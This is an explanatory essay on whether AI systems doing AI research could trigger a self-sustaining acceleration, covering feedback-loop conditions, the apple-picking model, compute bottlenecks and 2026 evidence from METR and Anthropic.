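Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population rose with its size for most of history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that day a little over 8 billion people were alive. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s, then slowed as richer families had fewer children, so although new ideas kept coming, they no longer led to more people.

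Estimates of world output since 10,000 BC give a similar curve. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to them, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Ben Garfinkel objected that the figures for most of that period are rough guesses. They fit about as well with long periods of slow, fairly steady growth separated by a few economic revolutions. On that reading, growth has no general tendency to accelerate that a forecaster could extrapolate.

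Until the 1960s, economic growth led to faster population growth, and so to more potential researchers. AI could restore that link, because a company can turn better software or higher revenue into more AI systems that do research, without waiting for children to grow up.

### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong such a loop has to be. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further algorithmic progress in two ways. They make the next improvement harder or easier to find, which is the effect β describes in the idea production function. They also make AI models more capable, so the models do more research.

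The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. If computing and human staff stay fixed, growth accelerates by itself only if

(1 − β) + (elasticity of discovery to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

For example, suppose β is 0.6, so the first term is 0.4. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 1%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the total is 0.9. If it speeds up discovery by 0.7%, the total is 1.1. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, then in two years they would improve 2.5-fold a year with a total of 0.9 and 4.1-fold a year with a total of 1.1. After nine years, the growth rate would have halved in the first case, and the formula would make it infinite in the second. A small difference in the strength of the loop therefore takes time to show but eventually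 has a large effect.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, each generation of machines will improve the next by less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of a very weak feedback loop. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved library trips for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, but this was nowhere near enough to keep photocopiers improving.

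Revenue creates further feedback loops. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Growth could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their estimate, partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower.

### Is the loop strong enough?

To estimate the strength of the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They rearrange the condition as

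return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. In Epoch's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to get about 15% more research done by switching to the newer model.

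The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If AI gave no gain then, productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, which is about 9% per point because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% per point, it would have risen about ninefold.

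Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. It also covers only the work people do, which is one part of research effort. Both problems suggest the true average was below 9%. But the average includes early models that helped little, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list for growth in algorithmic efficiency is tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The threshold would rise if research effort grew faster than they assume. Effort may well have done so, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

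An experiment could replace the engineers' guesses. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. If the two models were four ECI points apart, the speedup would be about 16% per point. But AI does best at this kind of work, and the gain on one such task is larger than the gain in research effort as a whole.

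### More capable AI or more of it?

AI can improve by learning to do tasks that only people could do before, or by doing its existing tasks with less computing. A single measure of capability doesn't separate these two kinds of progress, but the difference matters when the supply of chips is fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that a self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

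In the long run, the pace of research depends on whichever improves more slowly, the cost of running AI or the range of tasks it can do. If AI only became cheaper to run, the tasks that still needed people would limit research. If it only learned new tasks, the same chips would have to cover more and more work, and the number of AI researchers they could run would stop growing.

Tadepalli measures each kind by a return, which has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth in the work AI does per unit of computing, divided by the growth in research effort. Tadepalli estimates it at 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. The longest tasks roughly follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.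 After adjusting for how much people slow down the rest of the research, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an acceleration, because the input ranges come from noisy historical data. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs. Knowing the growth rate of METR's time horizons, the most closely watched trend in AI, would remove almost none, and even a much faster rise in them would hardly change the answer in this model.

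The capability estimate also depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. If very long projects make up a larger share of real research, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of it.

### The apple-picking model

In these models, an improvement adds the same amount of progress whether a person or an AI finds it. Cunningham and Shetty instead suppose that there are some discoveries AI can't make. They compare possible discoveries to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower but can reach them all.

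Let λ be the share of discoveries that AI agents can reach. If r_A and r_H are the rates at which agents and people find discoveries, and x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on each, the share of the stock that remains is

λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the discoveries and work ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1. At first, agents are the better investment. Their advantage shrinks as they use up the discoveries within reach, and it disappears once spending on them reaches

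x_A = (1/r_A) ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)] = ln 13.5 = 2.6

By then, agents have made 56% of all the discoveries. People would have needed 8.1 units of spending to do the same. After that, the money is better spent on people, and no amount of spending on the same agents can take the total past 60%.

| What the money buys | Spending | Share of the stock discovered | Human spending needed for the same result |
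|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that reach 60% | 2.6 | 56% | 8.1 |
| Then the same agents again | 2.6 | 4% | 1.0 |
| Or, instead, new agents that reach 80% | 2.4 | 22% | 6.9 |

The second row shows why running an agent twice differs from hiring two people. The mathematics results of 2026 followed a similar pattern. Repeated attempts by one model produced almost no further solutions, but better models later produced more.

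Agents can quickly improve a program that only people have worked on, but they add little if other agents have already worked on it. A test on the first kind of program will therefore overstate how much agents would improve one that a company improves with AI every day.

Cunningham and Shetty give examples from AI research. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language-model training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of them but didn't consider them novel research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, compared with 21% for Muon.

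### Jumps and lasting acceleration

In many models of AI research, AI makes people more productive for as long as they use it. If spending on people is constant and AI doubles their productivity, research gains an extra year of human work every year. In the apple-picking example, agents do 8.1 years' worth of human work almost at once. People then continue at their old pace, discovering about 10% of what remains each year. The two models predict the same total progress after about eight years, but at that point research is still advancing twice as fast in the first model as in the second.

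A forecaster who saw only the first few months of a jump could easily mistake it for a lasting acceleration. Frequent releases make the two even harder to tell apart, because a new model may arrive before the last one has made all the discoveries it can.

Jumps can sustain themselves if each one leads to a larger one. Cunningham and Shetty assume that an agent's reach depends on how many discoveries people and agents have made so far. Let f be the density of discoveries just above the current reach, and b the amount of reach that each discovery adds. If people contribute nothing further, progress sustains itself only if

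b × f > 1

If bf is 0.8 and a new model extends AI's reach by 10 percentage points, the next extends it by 8, the one after by 6.4, and so on, for a total of 50 points. If bf is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and they keep growing for as long as discoveries stay equally dense. The feedback condition also requires each round of progress to produce a larger one, but here that depends on what lies just beyond AI's current reach. A region with few discoveries can stop the process even if there are many more discoveries further up, unless people get AI past it.

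Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could be real but temporary, which they call a growth spurt. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one of them, making that step 10% more efficient at first makes the whole process about 5% more efficient. Once the step is ten times as efficient, it uses only 9% of the computing still needed, so another 10% improvement gains less than 1%. The loop may therefore be strong enough to accelerate growth at first but soon become too weak.

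Tadepalli objects that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant. In the model, agents pick everything they can reach in each generation, but a company's fixed number of chips might not be enough for that.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. A large increase in AI labour will speed up research a great deal if good ideas can reduce the number of experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the extra ideas will have to wait for computing power.

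Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, unlimited labour can bring unlimited research even with fixed computing, but if it is below 1, fixed computing limits how much research can be done. The table shows how much total research effort grows if computing stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

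| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. If all computing is equally useful for research, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless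 without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for estimating how those experiments affect research. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

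Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter". It pointed out that in other parts of the economy, inputs are often hard to substitute for one another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic that the loop can overcome diminishing returns. It identifies two main obstacles, fixed computing and the months needed to train each new model, and argues that companies could plausibly work around both.

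### A century in a decade

The same question arises on a larger scale if AI does research in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would then probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research-related thinking as all human researchers.

They use the idea production function with a β of 2.4, and discount parallel work for duplication, with λ (again the exponent on research effort) at 0.75. Multiplying effort by 100 for a year therefore counts as speeding up research only about 30-fold. To make technology grow ten times as fast straight away, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is

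21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

If there were no duplication, the same steps would give an increase of 290, so the discount roughly doubles the effort required.

Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Growth of about 3,000-fold, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale, would still be more than enough. In the full scenario, by the paper's calculation, technology would advance as far as it would in more than 300 years at the usual rate.

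Physical experiments raise the requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case where thinking accounts for 70% of research effort, and equipment and physical work for the other 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold. For their conclusion, they use a rougher estimate. They assume a 1,000-fold requirement without physical limits, then multiply it by ten to allow for them. The result is a 10,000-fold requirement, still far below ten million.

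This calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, as in the middle row of the table above. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, no amount of thinking could make up for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. They also note that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if medicine made no progress. But better mathematics doesn't make a drug trial shorter, and a century of progress would feel different to people if most of it came in a few fields.

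In a footnote, they credit the economist Phil Trammell with a harsher version of the discount for parallel work. Some research tasks can be done by many people at once, while others have to wait for earlier results. As researchers use up the first kind, each further increase in effort helps less. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises annual technology growth only to about 20%, barely above the 15% they need. That figure doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once it does.

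Their conservative scenario also depends on software. The computing available to run AI grows a thousandfold, and more efficient algorithms multiply that by ten thousand. Without the software gains, effort would pass the 620-fold requirement but fall well short of the 10,000-fold one. The argument requires algorithms to keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade, though it doesn't require AI progress to accelerate by itself.

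### Evidence from 2026

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The models failed to design evaluations that METR could use and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The apple-picking model would predict this if research that needs judgement is still high on the tree.

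AI may be becoming able to do more of the research, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of the decisions that human researchers and Claude made in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. But the comparison comes from the company that makes Claude, and how often Claude beats researchers doesn't measure how much faster research becomes.

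The most direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a stall so far, though frequent model releases could hide stalls between them. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

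A doubling in speed doesn't by itself satisfy the feedback condition, which concerns what would happen with fixed computing and staff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judges the evidence that more capable models add research labour to be much stronger than before, but the evidence that extra labour adds to total research effort to be only slightly stronger. A twofold speedup from labour rules out the most severe computing bottlenecks, but milder ones could still appear later. In the first row of the substitution table, for example, research would speed up almost normally at first and then level off at twice its original pace. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

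The return to research is also hard to measure for recent models. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that computing doesn't explain, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the computing used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. If researchers have overestimated the growth in computing, they have underestimated algorithmic progress. Correcting this would raise the return to research and lower the 15% threshold.

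Past gains from algorithms may also have depended on growth in computing power, as the Transformer's advantage did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power for training to use them. In that case, capabilities would level off if computing power stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because computing power was growing and they were looking for such algorithms. If so, they might find other kinds of improvement once that growth stopped.
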